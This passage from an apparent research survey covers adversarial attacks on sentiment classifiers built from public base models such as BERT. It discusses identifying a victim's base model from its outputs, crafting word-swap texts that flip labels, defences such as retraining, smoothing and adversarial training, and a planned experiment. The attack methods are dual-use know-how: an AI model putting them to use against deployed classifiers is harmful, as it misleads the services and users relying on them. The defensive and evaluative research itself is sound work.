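$$\sum_{x}\lVert w\circ\big(T_K(x)-V_K(x)\big)\rVert_2 > D.$$

Here $T_K(x)$ and $V_K(x)$ are the features of a training image $x$ at layer $K$ in the base model and the victim, respectively. The weights $w$ multiply the differences entry by entry, so that features that matter more to the next layer count for more. The owner can raise the threshold $D$ until accuracy begins to fall. Training the face classifier this way took two hours instead of several minutes.

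They also tried a defence that needs no retraining. It drops random pixels from the image before classifying it, repeats this three times, and takes the majority vote.

| Victim and defence | Accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, no defence | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces, about 40% of pixels dropped | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.47% |
| Faces, retrained | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
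| Irises, no defence | 88.27% | 100% | 100% |
| Irises, 2% of pixels dropped | 51.93% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Irises, retrained | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.83% |

(The defence tests on irises started from a targeted success rate of 100%, not the 95.9% of the main experiment.)

Retraining usually stopped the attacker from getting the label they wanted, but the classifier still mislabelled more than nine in ten altered images. This matters for a sentiment classifier with two labels, because any mistake gives the attacker the label they want. The last column probably overstates the danger to sentiment classifiers, though, because a face classifier has 64 possible wrong labels.

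Retraining worked better against identification. Even with the right base model, the average Gini coefficient rose above 0.9846, practically the maximum for a classifier with 65 labels. Chen and colleagues tested both types of defence against their paired inputs, using 21 victims that sorted small photographs into ten classes. Their input perturbation cropped each image to a random 85% of its area and enlarged the crop. The last three columns show how many victims the test identified when the attacker matched features at the last block of layers or one or two blocks earlier.

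| Defence | Average accuracy | Last block | One earlier | Two earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Input perturbation | 72.3% | 13 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Representation distance | 79.1% | 7 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 5 of 21 |

Random guessing among the seven candidates would identify three victims on average, so the distance defence removed most of the attacker's advantage. An attacker who knows about the defence might match earlier layers, hoping that retraining changed them less, but this didn't help. The researchers left stronger adaptive attacks to later work.

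The accuracy gain probably comes from retraining all the layers, which Chen and colleagues note may work like fine-tuning. Some of the protection may also come from this retraining, but they don't report a comparison with victim models fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

A large distance from the base model doesn't guarantee protection. Suppose retraining merely added the same vector $k$ to every feature vector, so that $V(x) = T(x) + k$. The distance could be as large as the owner liked, but for any two inputs

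$$V(x') - V(x) = T(x') - T(x),$$

so two inputs that match in the base model would still match in the victim. The Gini test would fail, because a zero vector would become $k$, but paired inputs would work as well as before. Chen's results show that the retrained image classifiers changed in more useful ways than this. An owner should still test the defence by trying to identify the classifier, not just by measuring the distance.

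Both teams tested only images. The method is easy to apply to BERT, since the owner can compute the pooled vector in both models and reward the difference during training. It may add little to a conventionally fine-tuned classifier, whose vectors are already far from the base model's. It also leaves the tokeniser unchanged, so the clues from capitals, emoji and length remain.

Wang and colleagues saw no clear way for attackers to counter retraining, because attackers don't have the victim's training data and so can't reproduce the new features. That argument is weaker for sentiment classifiers. Public reviews are plentiful, and a surrogate model trained on them can produce adversarial texts that transfer to the victim even if its features don't exactly match the victim's.

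### Perturbing the input text

The owner can delete random words or replace them with synonyms before classification, which is the text equivalent of dropping pixels from an image. A nonsense string crafted to match a review's vector would probably stop matching after a few replacements. But random changes can also damage ordinary reviews, especially short ones. Deleting 15% of the words removes about one word from "A warm, funny and quietly moving film", but losing "not" from "not bad" would reverse its meaning.

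An attacker who knows about the defence can prepare for it. Wang and colleagues point out that someone crafting an adversarial image can include the random dropping in the search, so that the finished image still fools the classifier. The same reasoning applies to text. During identification, the attacker can also repeat each query until the randomness averages out, though this takes more queries.

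A related defence adds the randomness inside the classifier. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested this method, AdvFooler, on classifiers that already had adversarial training. On IMDB, it raised one classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 28.9% to 50.3%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.33% to 92.22%. The improvement may be much smaller against texts that a base-only attacker prepares in advance. Random changes in the victim's scores can mislead TextFooler's search, but a base-only attacker never sees those scores.

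### Returning only a label

The owner can return only the predicted label and withhold the probabilities. Without the probabilities, an attacker can't run the Gini test, fit the output layer to the scores, or use TextFooler to rank words. The owner loses little if users need only the label.

Withholding scores doesn't stop Chen's paired inputs, which need only labels. Adding noise to the scores or rounding them doesn't stop those inputs either, as long as the most probable label stays the same. An attacker can still train a surrogate without scores, although the resulting adversarial texts were less effective in the experiments by He's team. A base-only attack doesn't use the victim's scores.

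### Training on adversarial texts

In adversarial training, the owner attacks their own classifier, gives each altered text $x'$ the label $y$ of the original text $x$, and trains on both:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \big[L_\theta(x,y) + L_\theta(x',y)\big].$$

Jin and colleagues added altered film reviews that had fooled BERT to its training set. TextFooler then succeeded less often and had to change more words. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) used a faster attack, A2T, to train BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. The training also helped against attacks not used in training. It could improve accuracy on ordinary reviews, but a variant of A2T that took replacement words from a masked language model tended to lower that accuracy.

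Other studies report larger drawbacks. *FireBERT* (2020) made BERT classifiers harder to fool with TextFooler, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary texts ranged from insignificant to 10–20%, depending on the method. Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on three bias-detection tasks in turn, with adversarial texts making up 10% of the training data. After all three tasks, the A2T attack succeeded less often on gender bias (26.4% instead of 33.1%) but more often on hate speech (25.3% instead of 21.6%).

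The most recent sentiment results, from *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), are for Bangla. They cover five base models on four datasets of comments and articles with three labels. Each classifier was trained on paraphrased texts, on texts translated into English and back, or on adversarial texts from all the attacks. Training on texts from all the attacks left the lowest success rates, but BAE still changed 51.7% of correct labels and TextFooler 30.9%. With paraphrases alone, these rates were 56.2% and 33.5%.

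These results show which training worked best, but not how much it helped, because the researchers haven't yet reported the same attacks on undefended classifiers. They also used a single random seed and didn't ask people whether the altered texts kept their sentiment. Many of the Bangla flips may be invalid, since readers in Dyrmishi's study often disagreed with the original labels of English texts altered by BAE.

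Invalid flips can harm training too. If an attack changes "good" to "bad" and the owner trains on the result as a positive review, the classifier learns to ignore "bad". An owner should check the altered texts, or at least use an attack that rarely changes their sentiment.

The main weakness of adversarial training is that it may not protect against kinds of changes that weren't used in training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked classifiers by adding a short string of tokens to the end of each text. In each round of training, they made 200 new adversarial texts against the current model and mixed some of them with clean ones. After five rounds, the attack's success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, usually with no loss of accuracy on clean texts. The training also protected against a weaker attack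 that added tokens at the end. But on a spam task, no model reliably resisted the attack when the string was at the start.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power each side needs on that task. When the owner doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to keep the same success rate. That held for every model size they studied, although attacking larger models took relatively more compute. Their attackers had the victim's weights or could query it throughout, so an attacker with only the base model would probably find it harder to maintain its success rate.

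### Guarantees against synonym swaps

Adversarial training can't cover every combination of substitutions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word up to eight similar replacements, which gave the median IMDB review $10^{31}$ possible versions. Training a small convolutional network on random substitutions raised its accuracy under a genetic attack from 7.9% with ordinary training to only 35.2%.

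The owner cannot block synonym swaps by merging each group of synonyms into a single word before classification, because chains of near-synonyms connect words with opposite meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, merging would put 19,122 into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Jia and colleagues instead calculated the worst score that any allowed combination of replacements could produce. Suppose a simple classifier adds up one number per word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. If the allowed replacements in a three-word review have numbers from 0.4 to 0.9 for the first word, 0.2 to 0.8 for the second and 0.1 to 0.5 for the third, the total can't fall below 0.7, so no combination flips the label. Interval bound propagation extends this calculation through every layer of a network, and training then pushes the worst case towards the correct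 label.

For 74.2% of IMDB reviews, the resulting network provably classified every allowed version correctly. It classified 75.0% of reviews correctly under the genetic attack. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. The method suits small networks because the bounds become looser with every operation, and Jia's team didn't apply it to BERT.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, obtained a guarantee for BERT with randomised smoothing. The owner makes many copies of a review, replaces words at random in each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Let $g$ be the share of random versions labelled positive. If an attacker swaps a word for a listed synonym, the random replacements for the new word largely overlap with those for the old one, so $g$ can't change much. If $q_i$ is the smallest such overlap for word $i$, the change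 is at most

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i,$$

and with two labels a positive verdict is safe whenever $g > \tfrac{1}{2} + q_X$. For example, if three words each have an overlap of 0.9 and the rest have no synonyms, $q_X$ is 0.271, so more than 77.1% of the random versions must come out positive. With ten such words, the requirement would exceed 100% and no guarantee would be possible. Long reviews can still qualify because the overlap is complete for any word whose chain of synonyms contains fewer than 100 words.

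Smoothed BERT was provably correct on 87.35% of IMDB reviews. Undefended BERT had 91% accuracy, which TextFooler cut to 20.1%. Smoothing probably works because adversarial versions of a review are rare, though easy to find by searching. For BERT on IMDB, *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found at least one harmful combination of substitutions for 89.9% of the reviews tested. Yet 90.66% of reviews kept their label more than 90% of the time when the substitutions were random.

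The guarantee holds however much the attacker knows about the defence or the base model, but it covers only substitutions on the owner's list, not triggers, misspellings or rewritten sentences. It can also cover far fewer texts on other datasets. On an Amazon dataset, Ye and colleagues could certify only 24.92% of texts with a convolutional network, compared with 81.16% on IMDB.

Smoothing is expensive too. At Valdes Gonzalez's estimated prices, running 100 versions of each of a million IMDB reviews through a fine-tuned model would cost $1,200 to $3,300, possibly more than prompting a large language model once per review. Ye and colleagues also froze BERT and trained only the top layer, which is the easiest design to identify. A more recent paper, *CluCERT* (2025), applies smoothing to large language models.

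### Larger base models and other tuning methods

A larger base model sometimes helps. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Pythia family on IMDB and attacked them with suffixes optimised for each review. The attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time on the largest, with about 12 billion. But in spam detection, some models were easier to fool than models one-fiftieth their size. Larger models from a newer family, Qwen2.5, were also somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam.

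In Turbal and colleagues' tests, larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones after ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over three bias-detection tasks and two attacks, the attack success rate was 46.5% for BERT and 49.2% for BERT-large, and 41.5% for RoBERTa and 40.6% for RoBERTa-large. However, an extra stage of training on a related dataset tended to harm larger models less.

The same study gives no reason to expect that LoRA protects a classifier. Attacks on three models tuned with LoRA succeeded 49% to 56% of the time before any extra training stage, although each model had at least 1.5 billion parameters. In the closest comparison, attacks succeeded 49.5% of the time on the largest GPT-2 model, tuned with LoRA, and 44.2% of the time on the next largest, which was fully fine-tuned. Because the two models differ in both size and tuning method, we can't attribute the gap to LoRA.

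The choice of base model may matter more than its size. In the Bangla study, the BAE attack fooled classifiers built on MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for BanglishBERT. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that MuRIL's broader vocabulary helps, but they didn't test this explanation.

An owner could also combine classifiers built on several base models and take a majority vote. Wang and colleagues proposed this without testing it, and noted that an attacker who expects it could try to fool all the models at once. Other researchers had already defeated such ensembles of image classifiers when they had the weights. An attacker working with text can also target several surrogate models at once, as Yuan's team did, so a vote may not protect the owner for long.

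## What experiment would show that the attack works on language?

An owner considering these defences would first want to know whether the attack works on sentiment classifiers. The existing studies used different models, tasks and kinds of access, so nobody can simply combine their results. One experiment could mostly answer this question with a few hundred small classifiers, a few thousand altered reviews and a panel of human readers.

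### Four claims that need separate proof

"The attack works" combines four claims:

1. An attacker can identify the base model from the victim classifier's answers.
2. Knowing the base model raises the flip rate.
3. The flips are valid, meaning that people still read the altered texts as praise.
4. The whole chain works on a classifier that the attacker did not build.

Any of these could be true while another is false. For instance, the attack could succeed even if the choice of base model made no difference.

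The claim about identification has some direct support on sentiment. It comes from a fuller version of the study by Fu and colleagues, which covers text as well as images. Other identification work has needed images or generated text. The researchers froze six base models, including RoBERTa and two sizes of BERT, and trained a small network on top of each for four text datasets. They wrote 20 two-word phrases and searched for 16-character gibberish strings that had nearly the same vector as a phrase in one candidate model. They built each string one character at a time, keeping the 150 best at each step. As with images, matching labels for a string and its phrase pointed to the right candidate.

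Using only labels, the attack identified the base model of 14 of the 24 text classifiers. Among the sentiment classifiers, it identified three of six victims for SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, and five of six for Yelp. It returned no match for the remaining victims and never returned a wrong one. A strict cut-off caused most of the failures. On the published scores, choosing the highest-scoring candidate would have correctly identified 11 of the 12 sentiment victims, but that rule always selects a candidate, even when the right one isn't on the list.

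The researchers built all of these victims on frozen base models. No two candidates shared both a tokeniser and an architecture, so the test didn't require telling models apart by their weights alone. The test took about 2,420 queries per victim.

The table sets the main text studies against the four claims. A dash means that the study offers no clear evidence on the claim.

| Study | Base identified? | Does the right base raise flips? | Are the flips valid? | Victim built by others? |
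|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Yes, if frozen | – | – | – |
| Foley and colleagues | From generated text | – | – | Identification only |
| Merkhofer and colleagues | From generated text | – | – | Identification only |
| Zhang and colleagues | From multiple-choice answers | – | – | – |
| Pal and Tople | Assumed known | Not isolated | Not checked | – |
| Xu, Chen and colleagues | Assumed known | Unclear | – | – |
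| Xu and Wang | Assumed known | Unclear | – | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | – | Mixed with other factors | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | – | Yes, against word vectors | – | – |
| He and colleagues | – | Yes, on news topics | – | – |
| Mozes and colleagues | – | – | Mostly, for TextFooler | – |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | – | – | Depends on the attack | – |

None of these studies ran the whole attack on a text classifier. The closest precedent is Fu and colleagues' case study on images. They identified the image model inside LLaVA, a public system that answers questions about pictures, and used it to craft mosaic-like images that led LLaVA to write text the attackers had chosen.

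### Victims with a known history

The experimenters should build most of the victims themselves, because they need to know the right answer and vary one thing at a time.

| What varies | Choices |
|---|---|
| Base models on the attacker's list | Two BERT-base models with different weights, BERT-base trained further on tweets, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT |
| Base models missing from the list | A third BERT-base with its own weights, XLNet |
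| Reviews | Rotten Tomatoes sentences, IMDB, Yelp |
| Training method | Frozen base with a new output layer, LoRA, full fine-tuning |
| Training seeds | Three for each combination |

This makes 8 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 216 victims, of which 162 have a base model on the list.

The three BERT-base models matter most. They should share a tokeniser, an architecture and a pre-training text, and differ only in the random weights from which pre-training started. If texts made with one model work better on victim classifiers built from that model than texts made with another of the three, the weights must be responsible. Existing transfer results can't show this, because their models also differed in size, tokeniser or training data.

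The correct answer for the third BERT-base is "none of these", which is hard to get right. An attacker who relies on capitals, emoji and cut-off lengths would wrongly match it to one of the twins. XLNet is easier to reject, and an identification test that rejects only XLNet probably distinguishes families of models rather than individual ones.

Results from one review site may not hold for another. In their 2020 evaluation framework, Xu and colleagues changed one word per text with TextFooler. Accuracy fell by 28.9 points on Rotten Tomatoes sentences, but by 10 points on short Yelp reviews and 4 points on longer ones. They suggest that restaurant reviews use blunter words, such as "awful", which make the sentiment easier to classify. Their Yelp classifiers also had far more training data. The experiment should therefore train every classifier on the same number of reviews and include both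 short and long reviews from one site.

A seed sets the new layers' starting weights and the order of the training examples, so the experimenters would need several seeds to tell a property of the base model from a chance result of one training run. The victim models should also not be trained on another task between pre-training and fine-tuning. In one test by Turbal and colleagues, such training changed an attack's success rate on BERT from 25.4% to 19.0% with one extra dataset and to 33.0% with another.

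The attacker must not use the reviews that the victim classifiers were trained on. Otherwise, word patterns in those reviews could help the attack succeed, and this could look like a benefit of sharing a base model. The attacker could use Amazon reviews instead.

### What the attack has to beat

For each of the three datasets, the attacker takes 100 positive reviews and makes one altered version of each review with each of the six listed base models. The attacker can prepare all 1,800 texts in advance and send each dataset's 600 texts to every victim trained on that dataset. The experimenters can then calculate the flip rate for texts made with the right base model, with any wrong one, and with the one the identification test selects.

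The attacker should first run a pilot on separate victim classifiers to choose how to make the texts. The obvious options are to push the base model's vector from praise towards complaint, or to attack a surrogate trained on the candidate base. The attacker then has to fix every setting, including how to pool the token vectors, before the main test.

All versions of the attack should be equally strong. Xu and colleagues compared methods only at settings where they reduced the victim's accuracy by similar amounts, since a weaker attack can easily look more natural. They also found that TextFooler's texts, which barely cross the decision boundary, were less likely to fool a separate BERT classifier than those from two other methods. In the new experiment, each candidate model should get the same list of substitutes and replace the same share of words, say 15%, instead of stopping when the victim's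 prediction first flips. The substitutes should come from a checked synonym list. Yuan and colleagues left out BERT-Attack and BAE because neither guarantees that a replacement is a synonym.

Four controls would show where any success comes from.

The control for a wrong base model sends texts made with each twin to victims built from both twins. Sending one set of texts to two victims isn't enough, as the trigger results showed, and neither is sending two sets to one victim, because one model may produce stronger texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that texts made with twin A flip 40% of reviews on A's victims and 30% on B's, while texts made with B flip 20% on A's victims and 25% on B's. Using the right base model then adds 20 points on A's victims but loses 5 on B's, for an average gain of 7.5 points. Most of the 20-point gain on A's victims came from A's texts being stronger on both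 sets of victims.

**Victims trained from scratch** have BERT's tokeniser and architecture but start from random weights. There are nine, one for each combination of three datasets and three seeds. They inherit nothing from a pre-trained model, so any match from the identification test is a false alarm. Pal and Tople included a randomly initialised victim, but only in their test of how well an attacker could predict word scores. A transformer trained on a few thousand reviews may be inaccurate and easy to fool for that reason alone, so the experimenters should report its accuracy beside its flip rate.

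As a control, for each altered text, the experimenters make another version of the original with the same number of words changed, but at random positions and with substitutes drawn at random from the same list. If these random edits flip the label nearly as often, the victim classifier is fragile and the base model contributed little to the attack.

Because identification uses queries, a fair comparison gives a query-based attack the same number to use on the victim directly. The 2,420 queries in Fu's text experiment would be enough for TextFooler to attack about 14 Rotten Tomatoes sentences or two IMDB reviews, at the average query counts that Jin and colleagues reported. An attacker who wants to alter a single review would therefore do better to skip identification, provided the victim returns probabilities. Identification saves queries only when the attacker can use its result on many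 reviews. The comparison should state how many reviews the attacker wants to alter and include a version in which the victim returns only labels.

Identification needs a separate cut-off for deciding that none of the candidates match. Chen and colleagues chose theirs using practice classifiers trained for a different task. They repeatedly hid about half the candidates at random and looked for a cut-off that would accept the right model if it was still among the candidates and otherwise reject them all. The same procedure would work here with practice victim models trained on hotel reviews, for example. The experimenters should also measure accuracy at several query budgets, as Chen's team did, to see whether identification works with the few queries a cautious attacker can send.

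### What the readers judge

Human readers should judge whether each altered text still reads as praise, including texts that fooled no classifier. Unlike label flips, these judgements don't depend on which classifier is attacked, so one set serves all 216 victim classifiers. Judging every text also prevents researchers from quietly leaving out inconvenient cases.

The reading list would contain the 1,800 attack texts, 1,800 random edits and the 300 original reviews. The query-based attack makes different texts for each victim, so the experimenters could run it on 18 randomly chosen victims with 25 reviews each, which adds 450 texts. The total is 4,350 texts, or 21,750 judgements with five readers per text. No reader should see two versions of the same review, because comparing them would reveal what had changed. Each reader can therefore judge at most 300 texts, so the experiment needs at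 least 73 readers.

Xu and colleagues offer a workable procedure, in which readers saw an altered text without its original and chose "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell". Readers had to score at least 80% on a ten-question quiz to take part. After that, one question in every ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and readers had to stay above 80%. A separate question asked how natural the text was. The new experiment should ask about sentiment before naturalness, so that odd wording doesn't make readers suspicious, and should mix the texts so that nobody can tell which attack produced them.

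The original reviews give a baseline for how often readers disagree with the labels when there is no attack. In that study, readers gave 86% of unaltered texts their original label. If each reader is right 86% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three readers is right about 95% of the time, and a vote of five about 98%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real readers tend to misjudge the same ambiguous reviews. A flip should count as valid only if most readers choose "positive", and "cannot tell" should count against the attacker.

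### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack correctly identifies the base model of 80% of victims. Texts made with the right base model flip 40% of positive reviews, texts made with a wrong one flip 20%, and readers accept 60% of the flips in both cases.

Write $q$ for the identification rate, $R$ and $W$ for the flip rates with the right and wrong base models, and $v$ for the valid share. The chain turns this share of positive reviews into valid flips:

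$$v\,[qR + (1-q)W] = 0.6 \times (0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.216.$$

An attacker who used a wrong base model throughout would get $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, or 120 valid flips out of 1,000 positive reviews, compared with 216 for the chain. Reporting only the 40% flip rate would make the attack look almost twice as effective as it is.

A fairer comparison is with an attacker who guesses the most popular base model without running any test. If 40% of victims use that model, guessing gives $0.6 \times (0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2) = 0.168$, or 168 valid flips per 1,000 reviews. Identifying the base model adds 48 flips, which may or may not be worth 2,000 queries.

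The formula assumes that victims that are easy to identify are no easier to fool than the rest. That is doubtful, because freezing the base model should make victims easier both to identify and to fool. Suppose half the victims have frozen base models, and the attacker identifies all of them and flips 60% of their reviews using the right base model. The other half are fully fine-tuned, and the attacker identifies 60% of them and flips 20% of their reviews whichever base model it uses. The averages are still 80% identified and 40% flipped, but the full attack flips 60% of reviews on the first half and 20% on the second, or 40% overall. After human checking, that leaves 24%, compared with the formula's 21.6%. The experimenters should therefore count valid flips at the end of the full attack instead of multiplying averages, and report results for each training method separately.

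### How many texts, and how many victims

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect that exists, and by convention it should be at least 80%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) concluded that experiments in language processing often fall short of this. They also warn that a significant result from an underpowered study can mislead, because only overestimates of the effect are large enough to pass the significance test.

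Suppose the right base model gives a flip rate of 30% and a wrong one 20%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of texts needed in each arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21+0.16)}{0.01} \approx 290.$$

Detecting smaller differences requires far more texts. Distinguishing 25% from 20% takes about 1,090 texts per arm, and confirming the 1.2-point gap between searched and random five-word triggers on conventionally fine-tuned SST classifiers would take about 11,000.

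Altering the same reviews with both base models reduces the number, because reviews that flip either way or neither way no longer add noise. Card and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for paired results like these. Let $n_R$ be the number of reviews that flip only with the right base model, and $n_W$ the number that flip only with the wrong one. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_R-n_W)^2}{n_R+n_W},$$

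and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 200 reviews, $n_R = 30$ and $n_W = 10$ give a value of 10. If 15% of reviews flip with both models, 15% only with the right one and 5% only with the wrong one, about 155 reviews are enough to detect the same 10-point difference.

However, all of these calculations describe a single victim classifier. Even with 290,000 texts per arm instead of 290, the experimenters would learn only how much the right base model helps against that classifier. The claim is about sentiment classifiers in general, so the victims, like the texts, are a sample from a larger population.

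Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true base advantage from one victim to another, $m$ the number of reviews tried on each victim, and $\Delta$ the average advantage to detect. In the paired example above, a single review contributes a variance of 0.19. The number of victims needed is then about

$$k = \frac{7.84\,(\tau^2 + 0.19/m)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Nobody has measured $\tau$ for this attack. If it were 15 points, detecting an average advantage of 10 points would take 24 victims with 25 reviews each, 20 with 100 each, or 18 with 1,000 each. Using more than about 100 reviews per victim hardly reduces the number of victims needed.

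Victim models that share a base model or a dataset are not fully independent either. Rane reports a study of 36 fine-tuning runs in which an accuracy of 63.9% had a 95% interval of 49.9% to 77.8% when the analysis treated the runs as independent. The interval widened to between 41.7% and 86.1% when the analysis clustered related runs.

The design above has 54 victims built on the BERT twins, 18 for each training method. That is slightly too few to draw separate conclusions about frozen, LoRA and fully fine-tuned victims. Using five seeds instead of three would give 30 victims per method. They would still all come from one pair of twins, so a second pair with a different architecture would be a better use of money than a sixth seed.

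Formulas can't easily handle variation among victims, datasets, reviews and readers together, so Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The experimenters choose a plausible average effect and plausible variation at each level, generate thousands of artificial datasets, and run the planned test on each. The power is the share of tests that show a significant effect in the right direction. The pilot can supply the starting values, including how much readers differ from one another, which is easy to underestimate. Card and colleagues calculate that the most common design for rating studies, with three raters and 100 items, usually can't detect a difference of less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

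They also advise writing the analysis plan before collecting human ratings, and releasing the trained models and the anonymised ratings afterwards. The plan should name one main comparison, because with three training methods, three datasets and several wrong base models, some comparison will probably look significant by chance.

### Classifiers that someone else built

Even a careful team makes choices that favour its own attack, such as using standard settings and clean data. Testing the fourth claim therefore requires victim models built by people outside the team.

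A second team could build about 30 sentiment classifiers as if for a customer. They would choose the base models, reviews, length limits and text cleaning themselves, and tell the attackers only how to send queries. The attackers would submit their guesses and altered texts before seeing any results. The 2022 attribution contest tested identification in a similar way. Foley and colleagues instead chose popular fine-tuned models from a public repository that lists the base model each developer used. This approach is realistic and takes few resources, but an attacker could look up the answer, so someone else would have to hide the models' names.

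A test on a commercial service needs the owner's written permission, both for legal reasons and because only the owner can confirm which base model the service uses. Without that confirmation, nobody can score the identification step. The agreement should limit the number of queries and name someone who can stop the test. It should also provide a private copy of the service, so that altered reviews never reach a public page or change a real film's score. The owner should get the results, and time to respond, before publication. One or two services would be too few to estimate a general success rate, but testing them could reveal obstacles that the laboratory victim models lack.

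### Which results would settle the question

The experiment would confirm the full claim for a training method if three results held across that method's victims and the outside victims showed the same pattern. First, identification would have to beat guessing the most popular model. Second, the right BERT twin would have to beat the wrong one by a useful margin, say 10 points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. Third, the chain would have to produce more valid flips than random edits, a popular guess and a query-based attack with the same budget.

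Many possible outcomes would support a narrower claim:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Success on frozen victims only | The image result carries over, but ordinary fine-tuning protects a classifier |
| The right base beats RoBERTa but not its own twin | The attacker needs the right tokeniser or architecture, not the exact weights |
| Every base model works equally well | Texts transfer between classifiers, and identification is unnecessary |
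| Many flips, few of them valid | The attack mostly rewrites praise as criticism |
| Success on the team's own victims only | The attack depends on details that a real attacker wouldn't know |

Failing to find a significant difference would not by itself refute the claim that the attack works, since a small experiment can miss a real effect. The experimenters would need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any advantage worth having. If the estimated advantage were zero, ruling out an advantage of more than 5 points would require about 38 independent victims, under the same assumptions as before.

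A clear negative result on frozen victims would be the strongest evidence against the attack, because they are the easiest models for it to fool. It would suggest that swapping words can't move the internal vectors far enough without changing the review's meaning. A negative result on fully fine-tuned victims would be evidence only against the attacks tested, since stronger ones might still work, as they did on images.
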